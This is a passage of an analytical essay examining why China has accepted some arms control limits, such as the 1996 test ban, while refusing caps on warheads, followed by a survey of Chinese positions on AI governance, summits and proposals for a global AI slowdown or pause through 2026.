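The foreign ministry argued that China's reputation as a responsible great power was at stake. After France's last nuclear test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing, and many of the countries that objected were developing countries, which China wanted to lead. When China announced its testing moratorium, the government called it a response to "the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states" (Sha 1996, *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Head of the Delegation*).

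A government that wants to look good will describe its decision this way, so the statement alone is weak evidence. The ministry's arguments inside the government are better evidence, and they were also largely about China's standing. It also argued that signing would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further and would create peaceful conditions for economic growth.

#### Confidence in existing warheads

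China may have been able to accept a test ban for the sake of its reputation because it had finished most of its testing. In 1986 its weapons scientists warned the leadership that the superpowers might agree on a ban, and proposed faster testing to complete their designs before one took effect. The leadership approved. In 1999 the government said that China had mastered the design of miniature warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. The government was answering an American congressional report that accused China of stealing warhead designs, so it had a motive to exaggerate.

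China also used the negotiation to gain time. It tested six times in the 25 months to July 1996, twice its average rate, though it had tested just as fast in the late 1970s. Gill and Medeiros think its demands about peaceful explosions and inspections were partly meant to delay the treaty until the tests were done. The dates fit this view well, since China gave up the main exception it had sought in the same week that it announced its last test.

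Even so, the scientists wanted more tests, but the leadership overruled them. China evidently had designs good enough for retaliation, but not everything its experts wanted.

#### Learning

A government might also accept a limit because it has come to believe that restraint by all sides makes it safer. Alastair Iain Johnston considered this possibility in *Learning versus adaptation*, published in January 1996, eight months before China signed. The article distinguishes learning, in which a state changes its beliefs about what makes it secure, from adaptation, in which it keeps those beliefs and changes only its tactics because circumstances have made the old ones harmful. Johnston thought that adaptation explained most of the change in China's arms control policy. In later work he gave more weight to China's fear of being isolated and criticised.

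A government may sign a treaty because its views on security have changed or because it is adapting to circumstances, so we can't tell which from the signature alone. What officials said to each other is better evidence. Gill and Medeiros found that Chinese officials had justified the decision in terms of national interests, and saw no sign that the leaders had adopted a "co-operative security" view. Zou had written in 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development", which sounds more like adapting to a trend than welcoming it. China's later conduct is also evidence against a deep change in views, because it went on refusing limits on numbers and revealing little about its arsenal.

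China probably stopped nuclear testing both because it had tested enough to be able to stop and because it cared about its image. Its need to complete enough tests first helps explain why it held out until July 1996, and concern for its image explains why it then stopped although its scientists wanted to continue. The aid freeze looks secondary, and there is little evidence that learning played a part, at least among the top leaders.

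### Cheaper promises

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, as part of an effort to end the diplomatic isolation that followed its killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016), Sha said Chinese officials thought the treaty favoured the nuclear powers, of which China was one.

The treaty's members had to decide in 1995 how long to extend it. Sha had worked for an indefinite extension, but when he reached New York he found that Beijing had decided to support only 25 years. Opponents of an indefinite extension said it would let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons for ever. Sha says he changed his government's mind by arguing that many developing countries already supported an indefinite extension, and that a fixed end date would invite other countries to start preparing bombs.

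Sha told this story 21 years later and gave himself the main role, so he may overstate his part. But his second argument is the closest these cases come to showing that China learned something. China had once defended the spread of nuclear weapons as a way to break a monopoly. Sha argued to his colleagues at the time that their spread was in nobody's interest, "certainly not a nuclear-weapon state's."

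China may also have limited its supply of bomb material. Outside analysts believe that it stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in the late 1980s and plutonium by about 1991. Unlike the other four recognised nuclear powers, it has never announced a halt, so it could restart production without breaking a promise. China says it supports a "non-discriminatory" treaty banning such production, but countries have never managed to negotiate one. Like the test ban, a production ban would set the same rule for every country but constrain China more than the United States and Russia, which have far larger stocks.

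China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Each bans its class of weapon for every member. The chemical convention brings foreign inspectors into Chinese plants, so China was willing to accept some intrusion. But the United States and Russia had by far the largest declared stockpiles, so they had to destroy more weapons than China did.

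### Does China prefer equal bans?

These cases suggest that China accepts bans that apply equally to everyone more readily than limits that give different countries different levels.

| Agreement | Who is bound | Effect on China | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | All members equally | Would have ruled out its first test | Refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Two classes of member | Let it keep its weapons | Refused at first, joined in 1992 |
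| Biological weapons convention | All members equally | Little known cost | Joined in 1984 |
| Chemical weapons convention | All members equally | Cost its rivals more weapons | Ratified in 1997 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | All members equally | Kept it far behind in test data | Signed, stopped testing, has not ratified |
| Ban on making bomb material (proposed) | All members equally | Would keep it behind in stocks | Supports it, has announced no halt |
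| Nuclear weapons prohibition treaty, 2017 | All members equally | Would abolish its arsenal | Has not signed |
| Caps on warhead numbers | Levels for China never settled | Depends on the level | Refused |

China has never joined a treaty that gave it a lower limit than its rivals. But it has accepted or sought unequal terms that favored it. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, a status most members are denied, and in 1982 it asked the superpowers to cut their arsenals before it cut its own.

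There is also less evidence about limits that differ by country than the number of China's refusals suggests. Other governments have urged China to join talks on warhead numbers without settling what its limit would be. China spoke of equal levels in 2020, but only at the size of its own arsenal. Nobody knows how it would respond to a serious offer of a shared ceiling above that size.

Equal terms are not enough to get China to accept a limit. China had called for a total ban on nuclear weapons since 1963, but when 122 countries adopted one in 2017, neither China nor any other nuclear power signed. China could reasonably argue that the United States and Russia would keep their weapons while it had to disarm if it joined without them. An equal rule protects China only if its rivals also accept it, which is why Sha insisted that every country able to test must join the test ban.

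The two test bans show how much timing matters. Both applied equally to every member, but China refused the first before it had ever tested a bomb and signed the second, stricter one after 45 tests.

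## Is weakness the real reason for China's refusals?

China signed a test ban once its warheads were good enough, so it might accept a limit on warhead numbers once it has enough of them. If weakness explains its refusals, China should become more willing to accept limits as the gap with the United States and Russia narrows. The gap has narrowed quickly since 2020, but China still refuses. Either it is still too weak for its position to change, or it has other reasons for refusing.

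Three other explanations have serious backing. Some scholars think China's leaders want respect and a stable relationship with Washington before they discuss nuclear weapons. Others point to Chinese military writing that treats arms control as a struggle in which strong powers protect their lead. Still others stress that China has never been through a crisis like the one in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Those two countries reached their first nuclear agreements within a year.

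| Explanation | What should make China more willing | What should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A smaller gap, or a force that is sure to be able to strike back | Friendlier relations |
| Politics | American acceptance of China's government and main interests | The number of warheads |
| Struggle | The cost of being isolated, or a lead of its own to protect | American reassurance |
| Missing crisis | A frightening near miss | The number of warheads |

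### How far has the gap closed?

China has 620 warheads by SIPRI's latest estimate, which *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reported in June. It had about 290 in 2019, according to *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). It has also built some 320 missile silos since 2020. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon thinks China has recently slowed its warhead production but still expects it to have 1,000 by 2030.

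China is far behind the United States and Russia in warheads but much closer in deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) gives 3,748 warheads for the United States at the last official count, in 2023, and about 4,600 for Russia, or six American and seven Russian warheads for each Chinese one. Lewis estimates that China has about 492 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The United States had 659 and Russia had 540 in 2022, when they last exchanged figures. If China filled every launcher it has, it would reach about 642 and overtake Russia.

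The launcher count overstates China's strength, because China still seems to keep most of its warheads in storage. Even so, the count weakens one official argument. In February 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China's nuclear capabilities were of a "totally different scale" from those of the United States and Russia, according to Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026). That was true of warheads, but not of the missiles and bombers that carry them.

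### What is the larger force for?

Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that China has always sized its nuclear force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main threat. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, its leaders judged the force sufficient and stopped both the build-up and the production of bomb material. China had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, but the two countries were then close to being allies. After 2011 China's leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they settled the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16 under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012. In Zhang's account, China still wants a reliable ability to strike back, but now against a far more capable opponent.

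Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the Minimum*, written for the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, accepts much of this and adds that the United States might threaten to use nuclear weapons first in a war over Taiwan. That threat is more believable if American leaders think they could destroy China's weapons before China used them. Goldstein concludes that China wants an arsenal large enough to impress even the most hawkish officials in Washington. One of his sources, Hu Gaochen of Tsinghua University, thought China's deterrent was already adequate but that some Americans refused to admit it, which encouraged them to take risks.

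Whether China would accept a cap on its arsenal depends on which of these purposes it has. If it only wants to be sure it can retaliate, it could accept a cap in return for limits on American missile defence. If it also wants to convince Americans that they are not superior, it has to close the visible gap between the two arsenals, which a low cap would prevent. Some American officials suspect that China wants parity, or weapons to coerce its neighbours. Either aim would give it even less reason to accept a cap.

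### Respect before talks

Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment scholar who used to work in Beijing, makes the fullest case for a political explanation in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024). He reports an increasingly clear message from Chinese officials that China and the United States must stabilise their political relationship before they take up nuclear issues.

Part of the trouble is that "strategic stability" has two meanings. Western specialists use it for a nuclear balance in which neither side has much reason to strike first or race to build more weapons. Many Chinese nuclear experts accept that usage, but Zhao says China's political leaders never have. To them it means a stable overall relationship, in which the United States accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists with it peacefully and respects its "core interests".

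Zhao does not think American weapons are the main cause of the build-up. They improved gradually, and China did not expand its force much after President Reagan announced a vast missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Decoys would also counter missile defence better than silos, as would missiles that manoeuvre or approach from directions that American radars cover badly. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, senior Chinese experts were saying that the existing deterrent was still largely credible. Chinese state media then dismissed the silos as windmills, although a government responding to an American threat would have had good reason to say that it was building them.

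Some of these points are weaker than they look. If Zhang is right that China's force was aimed at Moscow in the 1980s, China's calm about Reagan's programme is not surprising (its calm in 2002 is harder to explain). China has also looked for other ways round American defences. In 2021 it reportedly tested a system that puts a warhead into orbit for part of its flight (Wu 2025, *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*). The official silence partly ended with the 2025 white paper, which blamed American missile defence and "war-fighting capabilities" for threatening stability. The experts' statements are harder to set aside, because they were the most likely to know of any military need for several hundred silos.

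In Zhao's account, the decision came from Xi. According to a professor at the missile force's college, Xi told its officials in 2012 that nuclear weapons had a constant role in political, diplomatic and military struggles. Zhao notes that Xi put political struggles first and military ones last. On the last day of 2015, Xi told the newly upgraded Rocket Force to improve its ability to provide "strategic counterbalance". In March 2021, as relations with the West got worse, he ordered the armed forces to "accelerate" work on a high-level deterrent. The five-year plan published around the same time did not include the word "accelerate". Zhao infers that Xi expects a bigger arsenal to make Washington accept China's rise and treat China more cautiously.

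If that is Xi's aim, a cap would take away a tool he is counting on, however safe the existing missiles were. Zhao also says that Xi has freed the military from earlier restraints on nuclear modernisation, while traditional nuclear experts have lost influence. In 1996 the foreign ministry overcame the weapons scientists' opposition to a test ban, which might be harder today.

Politics affects whether China will talk at all. China and the United States held arms control talks in 2023. In July 2024 China broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). The nuclear balance had hardly changed in the meantime, so weakness cannot explain why China stopped.

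China did not, however, accept limits on the number of its nuclear weapons in the 1980s, even though it had good relations with Washington. Its good relations with Russia have led to promises about using and aiming weapons, but not to a cap on either side's arsenal.

Relations with Washington improved again in 2026, providing a new test of the political explanation. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, China said that it would not discuss the growth of its arsenal, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). Trump raised "denuclearization" anyway and said afterwards that he had got "a very positive response". Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, announced that the presidents had agreed on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", but did not mention arms control. The White House repeated the phrase. China had obtained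 American endorsement for its own broad use of "strategic stability", though hardly the acceptance of its political system that Zhao describes.

In November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Lewis points out that the rest of their statement on nuclear weapons repeated one that the five recognised nuclear powers made in January 2022. Better relations seem to have brought China back towards talking about nuclear risks, but not about limiting the number of weapons.

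### Arms control as a struggle

*China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) traced a decade of Chinese writing on arms control. It found that the PLA's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages. Many Chinese strategists saw American calls for talks as a trap meant to lock in American superiority, weaken China's deterrent and win the moral high ground. This suspicion hardened under Trump and did not ease much when Biden replaced him.

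People who think this way will look for a hidden disadvantage even in a fair offer. They would expect results like the Soviet concessions under START I. Not every Chinese scholar draws that lesson from the Cold War. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu takes the American-Soviet talks as evidence that regular dialogue and openness about new weapons build confidence, and urges Beijing to learn from those talks.

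The struggle view also does not require China to reject all arms control. Hiim and Trøan found strategists who thought that American-Russian treaties could serve China by lowering the risk of war and holding down military spending. They worried that successful treaties would bring pressure on China to join. They also feared isolation, so a proposal with wide support is harder for them to dismiss than an American one.

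This outlook is hard to separate from weakness, because the side that is behind has good reason to think that limits favour the side that is ahead. Hiim and Trøan call the Chinese attitude overly cynical but not completely unwarranted, since American officials had made few specific proposals that would suit China. The two explanations would lead to different behaviour if China were strong. A country that had refused limits only because it was weak would become easier to deal with, while one that saw arms control as a struggle would use treaties to hold others back. China's insistence that the test ban should bind India, which had tested only once, hints at the second pattern, though China also had an ordinary security reason to want its neighbour bound by the same rule.

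### The missing crisis

*Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024), a Carter Center study, starts from the point that the two Cold War superpowers did little about nuclear risks until they had nearly gone to war. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and then signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States and China have far less experience of managing nuclear crises together, and they have made little use of the crisis links they do have. Smaller scares have not changed this. No new agreement followed when a Chinese fighter pilot flew within 20 feet of an American military aircraft over the South China Sea in December 2022.

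China has had nuclear crises, however. Wu lists American threats in the Korean War and in two confrontations over the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s, and a Soviet threat in 1969. But these crises did not create the fear that drove Washington and Moscow to negotiate, that either side might strike first because it thought the other was about to. China had no bomb in the 1950s and very few in 1969, so it could not have disarmed either power. It was threatened each time and learned to build weapons and hide them. Wu calls for "nuclear learning", including from other countries' experience, to change this, so he does not think China must wait for its own Cuban missile crisis.

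Crisis experience, or the lack of it, may help explain why China neglects hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. It does less to explain why China refuses caps. Washington and Moscow did not limit their missile numbers until 1972, almost ten years after the Cuban missile crisis, and by then the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. China signed the 1996 test ban without a crisis prompting it. A close call with the United States might lead to a working hotline, but there is little reason to think it would lead China to accept a ceiling on warheads.

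### Does the refusal refute the weakness explanation?

Since 1985 the American lead in warheads has shrunk from about 105:1 to 6:1, while China's stated conditions for joining reductions have become stricter. This refutes a simple version of the weakness explanation, in which China becomes steadily more willing to join as the gap shrinks.

Weakness could still explain the refusals if the ratio between the two arsenals matters less than whether enough Chinese weapons would get through after an American attack. CSIS estimates that the number getting through could still be very small in the 2030s. Wu writes that Chinese strategists are unlikely to see avoiding nuclear risks as an interest they share with the United States until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. China also kept complaining about American missile defence when relations improved. Gulf Today (2026) reported that,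 days after Trump left Beijing in May, Xi and Putin declared that the planned American missile shield threatened strategic stability.

Britain and France, which have smaller arsenals than China, have also stayed outside the American-Russian limits, and Russia wants them in any new talks. Both are American allies with no tradition of seeing arms control as an American trap, so a small arsenal can evidently be reason enough for a country to stay out.

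The threshold can keep moving. The United States will always be improving something, so China can always say that it is not yet safe, and no refusal would count against the explanation. Wu's version can be tested because it implies that, as China grows more confident in its forces, it should begin to accept measures such as launch notifications and greater openness well before it accepts a cap. The Shenzhen promise is a small step in that direction, but a warmer political mood would have produced the same promise.

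### Is the small arsenal now a pretext?

American sceptics think the argument about size has become an excuse. When New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department arms control official, said China was engaged in a "massive and deliberate buildup". William Alberque called the chance of any breakthrough at Shenzhen "near zero" (both quoted in Cook, 2026, *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*).

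In *Nuclear Posture and Nuclear Posturing* (2024), Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, distinguishes four ways of understanding Chinese nuclear policy: as moral posturing, as a calculated response to particular threats, as a way of adding to national power, and as a badge of great-power status. He argues that only moral posturing favours restraint, while the other three motives push China towards more weapons. Ford concedes that the evidence about Chinese thinking is inconclusive, and his scheme allows for real fear of American weapons as a motive.

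China replies that nothing has changed. In the 2025 white paper, as China Daily printed it, the government says it keeps its forces at the minimum level national security requires, and claims the "most stable, consistent and predictable nuclear policy" of any nuclear-weapon state. Lin Jian's refusal in February applied only "at this stage". Rust sides with China on this point, arguing that China refuses one-sided terms rather than arms control itself.

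China's claim that it keeps only a minimum arsenal is impossible to check. China has described both 290 and 620 warheads that way, and because it has never given a number, it could say the same of 1,500. Its claim that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia is true, but could still be an excuse for refusing. The way to find out is to make China an offer to which the argument about size doesn't apply.

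### An offer that would separate the explanations

Lewis has suggested that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the limit in the expired New START treaty, for as long as the others do the same. All three are already below that limit, so none would have to scrap any. Satellites can count missiles and bombers, so China would not have to admit inspectors. China could also keep adding warheads, which Lewis accepts as a drawback.

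This proposal would set a shared ceiling above China's present level, and China has never had to answer an offer of that kind. If China refuses limits only because it has fewer weapons, it should accept, since the ceiling would leave it room for about 200 more launchers. Acceptance would also be strong evidence against the idea that Chinese leaders see every limit as a trap. If the political explanation is right, China's answer would depend on how Washington was treating it at the time, especially over Taiwan.

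A refusal would be harder to interpret. Sceptics would call it proof that the argument about size was a pretext, but China could object that the pledge does not limit American missile defence, which would be consistent with what it has said for years. An offer that also covered interceptors would be a better test, though Washington shows no sign of making one.

For now, the evidence is good enough to set aside the absence of a crisis as a main reason China refuses caps, and to conclude that politics determines whether China will discuss nuclear risks. It doesn't yet show how much of the refusal comes from fear of a first strike and how much from the belief that arms control is a struggle, because China has never had a nuclear force it trusts during the time it has seen the United States as its main adversary.

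## What has China said and done about limits on AI?

No government appears to have formally proposed a cap on AI capability to China, just as none has offered it a shared ceiling on missiles. The best evidence of how China would respond comes from its own proposals on AI, the agreements it has signed or turned down, and its replies to journalists' questions about slowing AI down. The foreign ministry gives those replies on the government's behalf. State newspapers such as the *Global Times* answer to the Communist Party but often go further than the ministry. Chinese academics generally speak for themselves, even when they advise the government.

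### Human control and equal rights

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023. The government wrote in this short list of principles that developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also called for testing AI systems according to their risk, and for talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI.

The government also wrote that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It objected to countries that obstruct others through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". This was clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before.

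Equal rights would not be hard to reconcile with a limit at the same level for everyone, though they would be with a freeze that left American companies ahead. The principle of human control could even support a limit, since a developer who could not control a system would have to stop building it. But China did not say who would judge whether a system was under control, or what would happen if it was not.

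Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with the United States and more than twenty other countries. They agreed that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to work together on understanding the risks but did not promise to limit the models.

### The Geneva talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Biden administration sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while a foreign ministry diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI and complained about China's misuse of the technology.

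China wanted to discuss chips as well. In its account of the meeting, China said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions in AI. American participants also say the Chinese pressed the issue. The Biden administration had said beforehand that its technology controls were not open to negotiation, so the two governments disagreed about what the talks were for. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

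A government that thinks the stronger side is using safety as an excuse to stay ahead would naturally raise safety and trade together, so China's complaints about trade at the Geneva talks were not necessarily an attempt to avoid discussing safety. We cannot tell from the talks whether China would have discussed risks more seriously if the Americans had been willing to discuss chips.

### Humans and weapons

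In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a legally non-binding "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul. One of its points was that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it, although it had supported a vaguer call to action at the first such summit in The Hague the year before.

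On 16 November 2024 Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The document China had declined to endorse in Seoul two months earlier contained the same principle, so China must have objected to something else, perhaps other parts of the text or a process outside the United Nations.

China gave up very little in the Lima statement, since its leaders already kept tight political control over nuclear weapons. Xi and Biden did not agree on a way to check compliance, and their promise covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could still use AI to tell real missile alarms from false ones, which would affect what its leaders believed when they decided.

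### The 2025 action plan

Premier Li Qiang presented a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025 and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The government listed safety and controllability among the plan's principles and suggested common ways of testing for risks and sharing information about threats. It gave at least as much attention to spreading AI through open-source models, computing infrastructure and help for poorer countries.

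That September, Chinese cybersecurity authorities revised the country's AI safety framework and added the prevention of "loss of control" to its principles. Many Western researchers also worry that people might lose the ability to correct or stop an AI system. Chinese officials had begun to treat this as a real risk, but they proposed testing, monitoring and emergency plans and did not suggest a limit on how capable AI systems could become.

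### A slowdown with chip restrictions attached

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He thought a slowdown would eventually require cooperation with China. But he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world", and wanted the US to keep its edge by continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that Amodei also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres.

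Two days later a journalist asked the foreign ministry about the essay. Guo Jiakun, the spokesman who had turned down nuclear talks the year before, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, in Xinhua's English version (*Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). He called for "open and inclusive" AI development. In the remarks that Xinhua and ABC News quoted, he did not say whether China would slow down if others did.

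The *Global Times* was much more direct, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China", in an editorial published the day before Guo spoke. It also published the views of three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models are commercial rivals to Anthropic's own. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

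The *Global Times* chose these researchers for a story that took a clear position, so they may not represent Chinese expert opinion. Xiang's description of the essay was still broadly accurate, since Amodei wanted China to cooperate on pacing while the United States kept it from buying the best chips. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington restricted China's access to advanced computing power.

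China's commerce ministry also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI that month. Stan presents similar remarks by the ministry as a response to Amodei, but ABC News ties the monopoly charge to a different dispute. The FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used the technique.

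These reactions are weak evidence about whether China would accept a slowdown, because Amodei's proposal came with chip restrictions, which would change the effect of any cap. He also could not speak for the American government, and on 13 September President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins."

### The Washington summit

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Chinese and US trade negotiators met in New York and held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, the state broadcaster CCTV News reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

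He and Bessent were also negotiating over tariffs and investment, whereas the diplomats and security officials in Geneva had discussed AI on its own. The wider agenda may make it easier for China to raise chip controls, and for either side to demand progress on trade in exchange for progress on AI.

Xi and Trump met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November", while the State Council calls it AI and promised the exchange "in November". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to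 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also kept to "artificial intelligence".

Neither government mentioned limits on AI capability or explained the incident channel in these passages. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese company lost control of a model, for example, its government might prefer not to tell a rival that the model existed.

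Some analysts still thought the arrangements were useful. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make relations more durable. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang but reports no major breakthrough. The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, an area China had long neglected.

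### Did the November round take place?

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and noted that nobody had said who would staff the incident channel.

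Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month, although officials may have met without publicity. The known results are from the leaders' meeting, and the American side reported most of them.

Bessent gave the most specific account. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told the American broadcaster CNBC that both presidents thought humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. If China understands the agreement in the same way, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*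 (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each attack, or only that someone approves an operation in which AI then picks the targets.

Trump said that he and Xi both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In public, Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation that might hold AI back, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

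On that day China was the side asking for more joint work on safety. It also had less to lose from restraint, since Trump was defending an American lead. Xi committed China to nothing measurable, so his words are better evidence that China wants to help write the rules than that it would accept a strict one.

Three days before the meeting, the United States announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders did not settle their disputes over chips and export controls. China did not break off talks in response, although it had done so over Taiwan in 2024.

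### Would China join a pause?

In December, Amodei opposed a pause by American companies alone but favoured a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of getting such a pause, and especially of keeping it going for long, were very low, but that it was worth trying.

At the foreign ministry's briefing on 8 December, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether China agreed to coordinated measures of this kind to slow AI down, according to Yicai's Chinese business news report *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制* (2026). The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, did not answer yes or no. She said China had noted the remarks and that governments should judge the right level of regulation and "promptly improve measures to prevent it from getting out of control". The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) also quotes her call for "a global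 governance framework based on broad consensus". China wanted countries to discuss this at the United Nations and in similar forums.

Mao's tone was noticeably milder than Guo's in September. The question was different, since the reporter had described a pause binding everyone and had not mentioned chips. Relations with Washington had also improved in the meantime. Either could explain the change, and so could the safety of a vague answer, since Trump had rejected a pause and China would not have to honour a promise to join one.

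China's preference for the United Nations is also ambiguous. China has more support there than in groups led by Washington, and developing countries with no advanced AI industry would have a say. But a framework that needs broad consensus could take years to negotiate, while AI companies release stronger models every few months. A government that wanted a pause soon would probably also discuss one directly with the United States, where the strongest models are.

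On 18 July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that humanity must be able to press the pause button at critical moments. He was talking about testing and monitoring AI systems throughout their life cycles, so he probably meant that people should be able to stop a dangerous system, which is a much weaker demand than halting the development of new ones. Citing the speech as Chinese support for a development pause would be a mistake.

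Some Chinese experts have gone further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who briefed the Security Council at the same meeting, had signed an open letter that March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, which would have temporarily capped capability.

Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University, has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. In 2024 Xue co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science*, with the Canadian computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and others. They argued that governments should be ready to halt development of exceptionally capable models that showed worrying abilities. The same year Xue joined Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able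 to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

These proposals would limit AI capability, and they come from people with access to the government. Zeng and Xue are evidence that support for restraint in China goes beyond diplomatic language, but they have not shown that they can persuade the leadership. The government has adopted their concern about losing control of AI, but not the remedy of halting development.

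### Accepted, refused and left vague

| Measure | Would it limit capability? | China's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human control as a general principle, 2023 | Only if someone enforced it | Proposed it |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Signed |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, 2024 | No | Did not endorse it |
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | No | Accepted |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | No | Accepted, with details unsettled |
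| Human involvement in major military operations, 2026 | No | Accepted, according to Bessent |
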